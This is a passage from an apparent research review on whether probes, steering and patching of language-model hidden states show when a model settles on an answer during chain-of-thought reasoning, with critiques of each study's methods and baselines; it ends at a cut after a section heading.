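The task has the clearest effect. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* changed the task while keeping the model and the type of probe the same, and the answer went from readable early to unreadable until the end. Kudo and colleagues' results show the effect more precisely because their problems differ mainly in how many operations a value requires. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe was 100 percent accurate on values the problem stated outright. For values needed in the solution, accuracy fell to 35.8–50.6 percent when they took one operation and 17.2–22.6 percent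 when they took two. A model can recall a fact or do a short sum while it reads the question, but it needs the chain for longer calculations.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a different measurement and also found that the task matters. They applied each model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states (the logit lens) and counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability was above 0.3. They then measured the share of steps at which commitment matched whether the text had already stated the answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the model. Gemma-3-27B's agreement was 81.9 percent on a logical deduction task and 12.8 percent on MMLU-Pro.

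These scores should be interpreted cautiously because they vary sharply between Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 89.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version, 19.3 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version and 89.7 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. Differences in when the models reach their answers would not easily explain this variation, which may reflect how well the logit lens works on each model.

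A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. Boppana and colleagues compared probes on the same model, questions and labels, and their single-token linear probe stayed close to chance where the attention probe succeeded. A single token can be enough when the format is fixed, though. Kudo and colleagues' linear probes reached 100 percent accuracy because each was trained for one position in a fixed format, so it always read the same point in the calculation. In ordinary chains, the same position might hold a fact, a number or a comma.

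The Gemma result may therefore be due more to the probe than to the model. The probe read one token at a time, and none from the first part of a typical chain, where the early signal appeared in Qwen3-32B. Each round of training also used only about 330 questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues had thousands. An attention probe trained on more of Gemma's chains would help settle this. Reading somewhat more text may not be enough, since Han and colleagues didn't reproduce the early result with a 64-token window on a 7-billion-parameter model.

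Model size can't easily explain Gemma's late answers either, because Boppana and colleagues could read answers well before the end in a model of similar size. Size seems to matter mainly for what a model can recall or work out immediately. Kudo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For a value that took two operations to compute, probe accuracy before the chain of thought was about 18 percent at every size. For a value that took one, it was 50.5 percent in the two smaller models and 67.4 percent in the largest.

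None of these experiments changed only the label from the final answer to the correct answer. But a simple calculation shows that the label is unlikely to explain the Gemma result. Gemma answered about 86 percent of the questions correctly. If a probe matches Gemma's final answer with probability $q$, and its mistakes are unrelated to Gemma's, it matches the correct answer with probability

$$0.86q + 0.14(1-q)$$

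A probe that predicted 80 percent of the final answers would still score about 72 percent against the key, far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the arithmetic experiment, the final answers and the key are almost identical.

Finally, whether an answer counts as early depends on how much the model writes after finding it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that reasoning models often settle on a confident answer in a single step, well before the chain ends. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. In Kudo and colleagues' problems, the chain ends as soon as the model has the last value, so the answer is bound to appear late. If the model then checked its work for another page, the same calculation would look early. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* avoids this problem for Parity by counting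 from the step that completes the calculation.

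## Does the probe read a decision or the next words?

Suppose a probe outputs B at the token just before "B" in "so B looks right". It may have detected the answer the model favours, or only the letter the model is about to write. If the sentence were "so B can't be right", the model's hidden state at "so" would still need the information to produce "B", so the probe might output B just as confidently while the model was ruling B out.

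The imminent mention is the candidate answer that the model is about to write. At the end of a chain, it is usually also the final answer, so a final-answer probe can score highly there without detecting a decision. Han and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish probes that detect a decision from those that detect the imminent mention.

### Two probes at the same token

Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so its presentation doesn't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote out their reasoning with their separate thinking mode turned off. Qwen solved 98.7 percent of 1,040 puzzles, and Llama solved 51.1 percent.

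In each correct chain, Han and colleagues looked for the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one. They took the hidden state at the token just before that name. At this token, the candidate about to be named always differs from the final answer, so a probe that detects only one of them can't get both right. They then trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

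The candidates change from puzzle to puzzle, so the probe can't have a fixed row of weights for each answer. Instead, it compares the hidden state with a vector for each candidate:

$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (Vc_k)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised hidden state, and $c_k$ is the vector that the same model computes for candidate $k$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each vector to four numbers, and the score is high when the two sets of four match. For Qwen3.5-4B this takes 20,480 parameters.

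The two probes have different chance levels. With five candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 20 percent of the time. But the imminent mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would be guessing among four, and would score 25 percent. If $K$ is the number of candidates, the gap between the probes is

$$\Delta = \left[\text{Acc}(\text{mention}) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(\text{final}) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right]$$

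where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance in brackets, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Chains | Imminent mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6 (23.4) | 22.1 (18.6) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7 (24.4) | 24.0 (19.2) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5 (21.1) | 16.6 (17.3) | 51.1 |

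For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the probe predicts the candidate the model is about to mention at 73.2 points above chance, and the final answer at 3.5 points above chance. The result on Logical Deduction, from BIG-Bench Hard, is weaker evidence. The model named a wrong candidate before the right one in only 61 chains there, so Han and colleagues used a wider set of chains in which the model may already have named the answer.

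The last layer has to predict the next token, so a strong signal for the imminent mention is expected there. But the pattern also appeared in earlier layers of Qwen3.5-4B. The probe could read neither target at layer 16 of 32, but at layer 20 it read the imminent mention with 90.6 percent accuracy. Its accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer tested.

Han and colleagues also measured how accurately a probe could read the final answer around the point where the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before that point to 39.3 percent at four tokens before and 85.7 percent at one token before, then fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after. If the probe were detecting a lasting decision, its accuracy should not drop so soon after the model writes the answer.

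### Would the probe have noticed a decision?

A score near chance could mean that the probe is too weak to find the final answer. To test this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, accuracy on the final answer was 97.5 percent with the full vector, 31.7 percent with a tenth of it and 24.9 percent with about a thirtieth. Without the planted signal, it was 22.1 percent, so any natural signal of this form was probably very weak.

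The test can't rule out, though, that the model may represent its answer in some other form. It was also less sensitive on Logical Deduction, where planting a tenth of the vector gave 17.7 percent, barely above chance, so it could have missed a moderate natural signal there.

There may also be a weak signal on DecisionDepth. On a wider set of 883 positions, including some after the model had named the right candidate, the probe read the final answer 23.2 percent of the time, against a chance level of 18.7 percent. That excess passed the threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance. The excess in the main set was nearly as large but did not pass, perhaps only because that set was smaller.

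A separate experiment on MMLU shows why checks like this are needed. Han and colleagues tried to read the answer before the model began its chain, but their first probe failed to detect even a planted signal, so they drew no conclusion. After they changed how they represented the options, the probe detected a signal planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2 percent of the time. It identified the real answer 26.6 percent of the time, against a chance level of 25 percent. The second failure is more informative than the first, but it covers only one layer, one position and one kind of signal.

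### Control tasks and label shuffles

One earlier check on probes is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The probe gets the same inputs with arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. If it does about as well on these as on the real labels, its success reflects the probe's capacity more than the information in the hidden states.

In a similar test, the label shuffle, the researcher randomly reassigns the real labels, trains the probe on the shuffled labels and scores it against the true ones. For the imminent mention in Qwen3.5-4B's main set, the probe scored 14.4 percent. Training it with the real labels but a random position from the same chain gave 20.4 percent. Neither score beats chance, so the probe's original score of 96.6 percent depends on having both the right labels and the right position.

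These checks guard against probes that memorise their training data. Han and colleagues trained probes of up to 6.3 million parameters to read the final answer from hidden states before the chain of thought. Training accuracy rose with probe size from 30.0 to 95.9 percent, but held-out accuracy stayed between 15.7 and 19.3 percent because the larger probes were only memorising.

Neither check can separate a decision from an imminent mention. The hidden state does contain information about the next word, so a final-answer probe that relies on it will easily beat one trained on shuffled labels. To separate them, a researcher also has to train a probe on the imminent mention and compare the two probes.

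A shuffle can still reveal that the assumed chance level is wrong, as Han and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce the early readability reported in *Reasoning Theater*. They used a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and a probe that read 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the chain, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5 percent only at the end, so they did not reproduce the early result.

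Just before the model named an option it would not choose, a probe's output matched that option 79.4 percent of the time and the final answer 30.3 percent of the time. This resembles the DecisionDepth result, but the control with shuffled labels failed. It gave 42.6 percent instead of the 33.3 percent Han and colleagues expected, because models tend to discuss options in order, which makes some letters more likely to come next. Using 42.6 percent as the chance level leaves a gap of 33.2 points, but Han and colleagues calculated this only after the control had failed and don't count it as support for their main result.

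### Where the final answer is easier to read

Another of their experiments gave the opposite result. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU in thinking mode and trained attention probes that read every token so far. The imminent mention was now the first option letter the model referred to in the next 64 tokens. They tested the probes on 467 questions, at every position where that letter differed from the final answer.

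At layer 22, the probe for the imminent mention beat guessing the most common letter by 23.0 points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 62.8, a difference of 39.8 points (interval 33.6 to 45.9). At layer 31, the margins were 17.3 and 57.6 points. Han and colleagues set the rules for this experiment before collecting the data, though two earlier attempts with other models had failed their validity checks.

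The final-answer probe did more than copy letters from the text. At positions before the model had referred to any option letter, it beat always guessing the most common letter by 40.2 points. Across all positions, repeating the last letter mentioned would have gained only 17.5 points. In 242 questions, Han and colleagues could compare positions before and after the model first mentioned its final answer. The probe's accuracy was 73.1 percent before the mention and 90.0 percent after, so most of the signal was already there.

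The 39.8-point gap exaggerates the difference between the probes, because the final answer is an easier target. It stays the same throughout a chain, while the imminent mention keeps changing. Guessing the best single letter for each question would score 100 percent on the final answer but only 57.7 percent on the imminent mention. The final-answer probe still does better after adjusting for how much each probe could improve on its baseline. It achieved 86.8 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 32.4 percent for the imminent-mention probe.

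This result rules out an imminent mention of the answer as a general explanation for why final-answer probes succeed. It doesn't show that Qwen3-8B had already decided on an answer, because a probe could accurately predict the final answer before the model had decided on one.

The two results may be consistent if the answer becomes available at different times in the two tasks. Before Qwen3.5-4B began reasoning about a DecisionDepth puzzle, a probe read the final answer with 17.8 percent accuracy, which is chance. The model probably had to work the answer out, and may not have had one when it first named a wrong candidate. On MMLU, it can often recall the answer early. If so, the DecisionDepth result shows that a probe can read a candidate with 97 percent accuracy when the model may not have made any decision, rather than that a decision was hidden behind the next word.

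### The unfinished comparison

The two experiments differ in model, positions, probe and thinking mode as well as in task. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these differences by running two models on both tasks with the same kind of attention probe.

| Model | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | no result, because the imminent-mention probes did not train | final answer ahead by 35.6 points at layer 19 |
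| Qwen3-8B | no result, because an imminent-mention probe did not train at either layer | final answer ahead by 39.8 points at layer 22 |

The result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU is exploratory because a training check failed, though Han and colleagues wrote new rules for that case before they looked at its results. On the 415 questions that both models answered, the final answer's lead differed by 0.8 points between the models, with an interval of about 6 points either way. Qwen3.5-4B therefore shows both patterns, one on each task, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The task, probe, positions and thinking mode all remain possible causes.

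An empty cell doesn't show that the hidden states lack the imminent mention. For Qwen3-8B on DecisionDepth, the loss of one imminent-mention probe rose during training from 1.739 to 1.831. Guessing evenly among the candidates gives a loss of about 1.79, so the probe had learned nothing useful. But the model must have information about the mention by the time it writes the word, and on the same type of puzzle the smaller probe read it from Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6 percent accuracy.

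A probe can fail because of a wrong learning rate (as in one test in *Reasoning Theater*), bad starting values, or an error in the code that prepares its labels. So a low score is evidence that information is missing only if the same probe, trained the same way, can find similar information known to be there.

### Steering an answer chosen before the chain

Even a probe that passes every check may read something the model doesn't use. To find out, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what happens to the answer.

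Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers each. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the chain began. From 500 training questions per task, they computed the average state for chains that ended in "yes" and the average for those that ended in "no". The probe is the difference between the two:

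$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question's score measures how closely its hidden state points in the direction of $w$. The table gives the AUROC for telling "yes" chains from "no" chains.

| Task | AUROC, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
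| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

These scores probably aren't explained by the model being about to state its answer, because it still has to write its chain of thought first. The probe did worst on the logic task, where writing out the reasoning also helped most. Averaged over the five models, it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on that task, only slightly more than the 9.4 points on the sport task.

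However, a model could still change an answer that the probe was able to read. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain with one that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, the same questions on which the probe was nearly perfect.

To test whether the models use the direction, they added it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

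$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The questions were ones the model had answered correctly, and the steering pushed it towards the wrong answer. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another abstract of this work, reports that steering flipped the answer in over 50 percent of cases.

That figure needs a comparison, because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts the model, and a model that can only guess between two answers will flip half of them. When Cox and colleagues pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$, the flip rate generally leveled off near 50 percent. Steering along $w$ flipped more answers than this for every model and task. The difference was clearest for the two largest models, which were hard to disturb with random pushes.

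Some of the steered chains contained invented facts. In one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to call an implausible sentence plausible. Steering therefore affected the reasoning as well as the final answer. But this makes it less clear what $w$ represents. Cox and colleagues think it represents general concepts such as plausibility, from which the answer follows, rather than the answer itself.

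The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the model's state before the chain determined it, because Cox and colleagues kept adding $w$ throughout the chain and while the model wrote its answer. Adding $w$ only at the last token of the prompt would be a more direct test. The finding may not carry over to reasoning models. In the one they tried, a probe could read the final answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

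### Removing the answer direction

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to remove the answer. A model's output layer has a vector for every token, and a token's score depends on how far the hidden state points along its vector. If $d$ is the vector for the correct answer, scaled to length 1, the edited hidden state is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

They then counted how often the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths, up to 23 percent of the answers changed this way. On ProsQA, a planning task, up to 38 percent changed for a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 55 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one.

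These numbers are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. After the edit, the hidden state's component along $d$ is $(1-\alpha)(h \cdot d)$. A strength of 1 removes this component, a strength of 3 reverses it and doubles its size, and a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Strengths above 1 therefore push the model away from the correct answer rather than just removing a signal.

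In the late layers, where the effect was strongest for the 32-billion-parameter model, the edit lowers the answer token's score almost by definition. The result shows that the model needs this direction to produce its answer, but not that an earlier commitment passes through it. The samples were also small. The 55 percent comes from 20 questions, so the true rate could be from about a third to three-quarters.

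In another test, they changed the text instead of the hidden states. They selected steps where their measure of the answer's probability disagreed with the text and barely changed. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. So the model's answer didn't seem to depend on the text of the selected steps, which is better evidence that the answer was already available.

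### Recovering correct answers from failed chains

Kudo and colleagues used patching, which means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used it in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied a single hidden state from the chain of thought to the last token of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

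Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6 percent of the questions correctly with a chain of thought and 8.7 percent without one. After patching, it answered 99.5 percent correctly, including nearly all the questions it had answered incorrectly with a chain. Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.7 percent correctly after patching.

But a question counted as recovered if any patch worked. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the chain at every second layer, roughly 2,900 attempts for a chain of 180 tokens. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 percent chance of producing the right number, at least one would succeed 99.7 percent of the time.

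The share of patches that worked is better evidence. It was 8.1 percent in the median failed chain, far too high to be explained by rare accidents, and usually higher in successful chains. When Mehrafarin and colleagues took patches that had worked and replaced their hidden states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7 percent still gave the right answer. So most of the effect depended on what the hidden states contained.

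That content was often not a finished answer. When a patch led Llama-3.1-8B to write out full reasoning, the result was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent when the model wrote only an answer. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for those from the last quarter. Late patches and short answers should have done best if the chain were storing a solution that the model then failed to use.

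In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many additional hours a plane needs for an additional 2,000 miles. In the original chain, the model calculated 5 hours, then subtracted the 3 hours already flown and answered 2. After a patch from the word "Rate", it wrote a new calculation and stopped at 5. This shows that the model could solve the problem and that one hidden state was enough to get it started, but not that the model favoured 5 when it wrote 2.

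*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the method to 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers sorted the chain's hidden states by whether patching them in gave the correct answer. They averaged the states that worked, subtracted half the average of those that didn't, and rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction.

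| Accuracy over 25 tasks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
| Full chain | 69 | 77 |
| Direct answer, with each question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct answer, with one average direction per task | 46 | 50 |
| Direct answer, turned towards the states that failed | 9 | 16 |

The third row is less impressive than it looks, because finding each direction requires the answer key. The researchers tried the hidden states one by one and kept those that led to the correct answer. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task didn't help, and neither did training a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt.

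The last row shows that the same chains also yield directions that lead to wrong answers. Many of the tasks have only a few options, so it might be possible to find a direction for any option. Running the procedure with a wrong answer as the target would test this. If it worked equally well, the directions would show what can steer the model, but little about what the model had worked out.

### Swapping the next word

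Han and colleagues also tried to change the answer by editing hidden states. In their first experiment, they pushed Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states in the direction that would most increase a probe's score for another candidate. As a check, they applied the push at the point where the model writes its final answer, where it should have had an effect. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

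They then replaced the model's whole hidden state at layer 20 just before it wrote the name of a candidate B, using the hidden state from just before a mention of another candidate, C, in the same chain. The table shows how often each candidate came next, in percent.

| Replacement state | C comes next | B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| from before a mention of C | 70.0 | 27.7 |
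| from a random position in the same chain | 8.6 | 52.4 |
| from before another mention of B | 0.6 | 98.2 |
| original state plus noise of matching size | 0.3 | 99.0 |

The swap made the model write C in 70 percent of cases, and the other rows show that this wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. This is roughly what one would expect, since the hidden state just before a name must contain what the later layers need to produce it. More interestingly, the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of the 397 chains, compared with 0.3 percent when Han and colleagues changed nothing.

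This fits the view that the imminent mention and the final answer are separate. But the model could still read the puzzle and its own earlier steps after the swap, so it may have recovered from one wrong word. Chains nearly always recovered in the same way from the false corrections that Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted. Han and colleagues hadn't decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect, and they treat the experiment as exploratory.

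It would be stronger evidence that a hidden state contains a decision if an edit in the middle of a chain changed the final answer without changing the next words. Some of Cox and colleagues' steered chains look like this, because the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But the steering was still active when the model wrote that conclusion, so it may have affected only the last few words.

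## Do truncated answers make better training labels?

If the model had to answer right after "so B looks right" in the ticket chain, it would probably answer B, so a researcher could label those tokens B instead of C, the final answer. When a researcher tried this in 2024, the probes seemed to improve, but most of the improvement came from the models' preference for certain letters.

### An early attempt with small models

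The experiment used five Qwen1.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of which had reasoning training. The questions were arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, like the one about adding 10 to 50, each reduced to three options. Without a chain of thought, the models got 33.6 to 49.3 percent right, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. With one, the smallest model got 45.8 percent right and the others got 79.3 to 88.2 percent.

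The researcher first sampled ten continuations from the end of every sentence. When the original chain was right, nearly all the continuations were right too, even the earliest ones, except in the smallest model. When the original chain was wrong, the larger models' early continuations often reached the right answer, while later ones mostly repeated the mistake.

The forced answers were much worse. Even 60 to 80 percent of the way through a chain, they were barely more accurate than at the start. The models usually reached the right answer if they could keep writing, but they couldn't give it until they had written out the last calculation.

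Linear probes trained on the middle layer with the final answer as the label at every token gave the three options nearly equal probabilities for most of the chain. The probability of the correct answer rose above 90 percent only near the end, at the number that solved the problem and again at "The answer is". Neither replacing the linear probe with a small neural network nor training only on the ends of chains made much difference.

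The researcher then trained linear probes on the forced answers. These probes generally had lower test loss, sometimes by a lot. Early in the chains, their outputs split into two groups, which merged abruptly partway through. It looked as if the models had early answers that the final-answer labels had hidden.

The pattern was largely spurious. Without a chain of thought, the 0.5-billion-parameter model chose C on 74 percent of questions and B on the rest. Randomising the order of the options didn't remove such preferences, and the favoured letter sometimes depended on which sentence came before the cut. The two groups of outputs covered the first sentence. A probe can recognise that a token is in the first sentence and output the letters common there, without any information about the question's answer. When the researcher subsampled the training data to remove the imbalance, the groups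 largely disappeared and the results looked much like those from final-answer labels.

Forced answers could still be better labels for other models. The models tested here were small and old, and most couldn't answer until the last calculation, so there were few real intermediate answers for better labels to capture. The probes also read one token at a time, which worked poorly for Boppana and colleagues even where an attention probe succeeded.

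### Why a lower loss proves little

Cross-entropy loss depends on how predictable the labels are as well as on what the probe can read. A probe that ignores the hidden states and always outputs the overall frequencies of the labels has an average loss equal to their entropy:

$$H(y) = -\sum_a P(y=a)\log P(y=a)$$

With a chain, the smallest Qwen1.5 model answered A on 6 percent of questions, B on 39 percent and C on 55 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.86. Without a chain, the entropy of its answers is 0.57. A probe that learned only the letter frequencies would therefore have a loss 0.29 lower on the answers without a chain.

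The difference can be larger if the favoured letter changes along the chain. Suppose that 80 percent of forced answers are C after the first sentence and 80 percent are A after the second, with the rest split evenly between the other two letters. Over both sentences, A and C each make up 45 percent of the labels, so the entropy of the labels is 0.95. A probe that detects only which sentence it is in can reach a loss of 0.64. This is a third lower than the loss from predicting the overall frequencies, but the probe uses no information about any particular question.

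Forced answers can also be easier to predict for a legitimate reason. If the researcher always takes the most probable answer, the text up to the cut determines the label, whereas the final answer also depends on tokens the model hasn't sampled yet. If half of the continuations from some point end in B and half in C, the best possible forecast of the final answer has a loss of 0.69 there, but the loss for predicting the forced answer can be zero.

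Each set of labels therefore needs its own baseline, which should use the label frequencies at each position:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{probe}}}{L_{\text{position}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{position}}$ is the loss of a predictor that knows only the sentence number, so a probe that detects only the sentence number has a gain of zero. Han and colleagues follow the same principle when they calculate separate chance levels for the imminent mention and the final answer.

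A higher gain still only means that a label is easier to read from the hidden states, not that it is closer to the answer the model favours. For example, an answer is very easy to read just before the model writes it.

### Labelling stages instead of letters

Scalena and colleagues had more success with truncation, but they used it to label how far the model had got towards an answer. They cut the chains of three reasoning models after every sentence, added a suffix that called for the final answer and recorded the forced answer $\hat{A}_i$. They also recorded $p_i$, the highest probability that the model gave to any next token, as a measure of its confidence. Every sentence then gets one of three labels:

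- no-guess if $p_i \le \tau$,
- mid-guess if $p_i > \tau$ and the forced answer differs from the final answer,
- final-guess if $p_i > \tau$ and the two match.

The threshold is halfway between the model's confidence without a chain and with the full chain, $\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$. With invented probabilities, the ticket chain might look like this:

| Cut after | Forced answer | $p_i$ | Stage |
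|---|---|---|---|
| the question | A | 0.30 | no-guess |
| "240 euros" | A | 0.55 | no-guess |
| "so B looks right" | B | 0.92 | mid-guess |
| "which makes them 216" | C | 0.94 | final-guess |
| the full chain | C | 0.98 | final-guess |

The threshold here is 0.64. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in $p_i$ the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the model usually became confident in a single step. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in Gemma-4-26B's chains and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b's.

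In the ticket example, the largest rise is at "so B looks right", where the model's most likely final answer is still the wrong letter. An appendix to the paper instead describes $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token. That definition would move the boundary to "216", but B could then no longer count as a confident guess. The problem may be rare, since in the one test of it, cutting at the boundary gave the final answer in every chain the researchers kept.

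That test used gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. When Scalena and colleagues kept only the text up to the boundary and changed a fifth of its numbers, 61 percent of the forced answers still matched the original final answer. When they kept the whole chain and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, 95 percent matched. Changing half of the numbers instead lowered these figures to 27 and 72 percent, respectively.

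The comparison favours their conclusion, because changing only the later text leaves the reasoning that led to the answer intact. If corrupting the later text changes 28 percent of the answers, that text can still influence the model, even if it wasn't needed to reach the answer.

They also removed many chains before the analysis. They dropped questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They would probably have dropped the ticket chain, because it ends in a wrong answer. They also dropped chains in which different answers began with the same token, because $p_i$ doesn't distinguish such answers. This last filter removed about 9 percent of chains on average but 57 percent of Gemma's on AIME.

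### How well a probe learns the stages

The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. It takes an attention-weighted average of these states over a window of recent sentences, combines this average with the current sentence's state, and outputs probabilities for the three stages. The paper describes the stages as linearly decodable, but this probe uses attention and a nonlinear layer.

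Scalena and colleagues trained the probe on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested it on other MATH-500 questions, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The probe "fires" when it predicts final-guess twice in a row. The table gives percentages, and each model's second row shows the range over the three benchmarks other than MATH-500.

| Model and test | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Tokens saved |
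|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92 | 6 | 0 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b, other benchmarks | 69–97 | 3–20 | 0 | 6–35 |
| Gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62 | 16 | 25 | 55 |
| Gemma-4-26B, other benchmarks | 98–99 | 0 | 1–2 | 40–44 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen3-14B, other benchmarks | 78–98 | 0–21 | 0–2 | 13–55 |

A probe trained only on maths problems often worked on logic puzzles and science questions, which is impressive. But the paper's "detected" category seems to include any firing at or after the boundary. The paper defines detection as firing within two steps of the boundary, yet detections, early firings and misses add up to about 100 percent, which leaves no room for a separate group of late firings. The median delay on MATH-500 was also 9 to 30 percent of the chain. The probe fired exactly at the boundary in at most 27 percent of chains.

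The results for Gemma on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. An appendix reports 95 percent detection and no misses for the best probe, but the main results report 62 percent detection and 25 percent misses.

The table shows the headline saving of 55 percent twice, for Gemma on MATH-500 and as Qwen3-14B's best result on another benchmark. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first final-guess prediction saved 39 percent of the tokens and kept 89 percent of the full chain's accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent with a saving of only 6 percent. The probe does save tokens, but the larger savings can noticeably reduce accuracy.

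### Letters, positions and written answers

Letter bias is less of a threat here than in the Qwen1.5 experiment. The training questions mostly have numbers or expressions as answers, and the probe outputs a stage, so it can't score well by naming a favoured letter. Bias could still affect the stage labels on GPQA-Diamond, which has lettered options. A model that gives A a high probability before any reasoning might get a mid-guess label only because of that bias. Measuring the threshold from $p_0$ reduces this problem, but Scalena and colleagues report no test with reordered options.

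Position is a more serious concern, because nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's chains begin with no guess and end with the final one. A probe could therefore learn much of the task from position alone. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained probes to find the step at which a chain becomes unrecoverable, and none of the single probes they tested beat a rule that used only the chain's length. Scalena and colleagues did compare their probe with stopping at a fixed fraction of each chain. The probe was consistently more accurate when both cut the same amount of reasoning, so it must use something besides average position.

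They did not control for answers that were already in the text or about to be stated. If a sentence ends with "so x = 49", the forced answer will almost certainly be 49 because the model can copy it, and the hidden state at the end of the sentence comes right after the result. The commitment boundary could simply be the first sentence that states the final answer. Kang and colleagues' finding that models rarely change an answer once they have written it down fits this explanation.

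A text-only baseline would help to settle this. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of a chain's text, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were, to predict whether the final answer was correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Their probe, which uses hidden states, reached 0.81 on both, so most of its performance was available from the text alone. The commitment probe might have a larger advantage, but Scalena and colleagues don't report that comparison.

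Their labels also don't fully avoid the problem with final answers. At "so B looks right", the label is mid-guess because the chain later ends with C. If the chain had continued differently from that point and ended with B, the same hidden states would be labeled final-guess. To separate the two labels, the probe has to predict whether the model will change its answer.

Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe on a similar target: whether the current forced answer matches the final one. Using the probe to stop reasoning early saved 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B and lost less than 2 percent in accuracy. But neither experiment tests whether forced answers are better labels for the answer the model currently favours.

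### Why train a probe if truncation already gives the answer?

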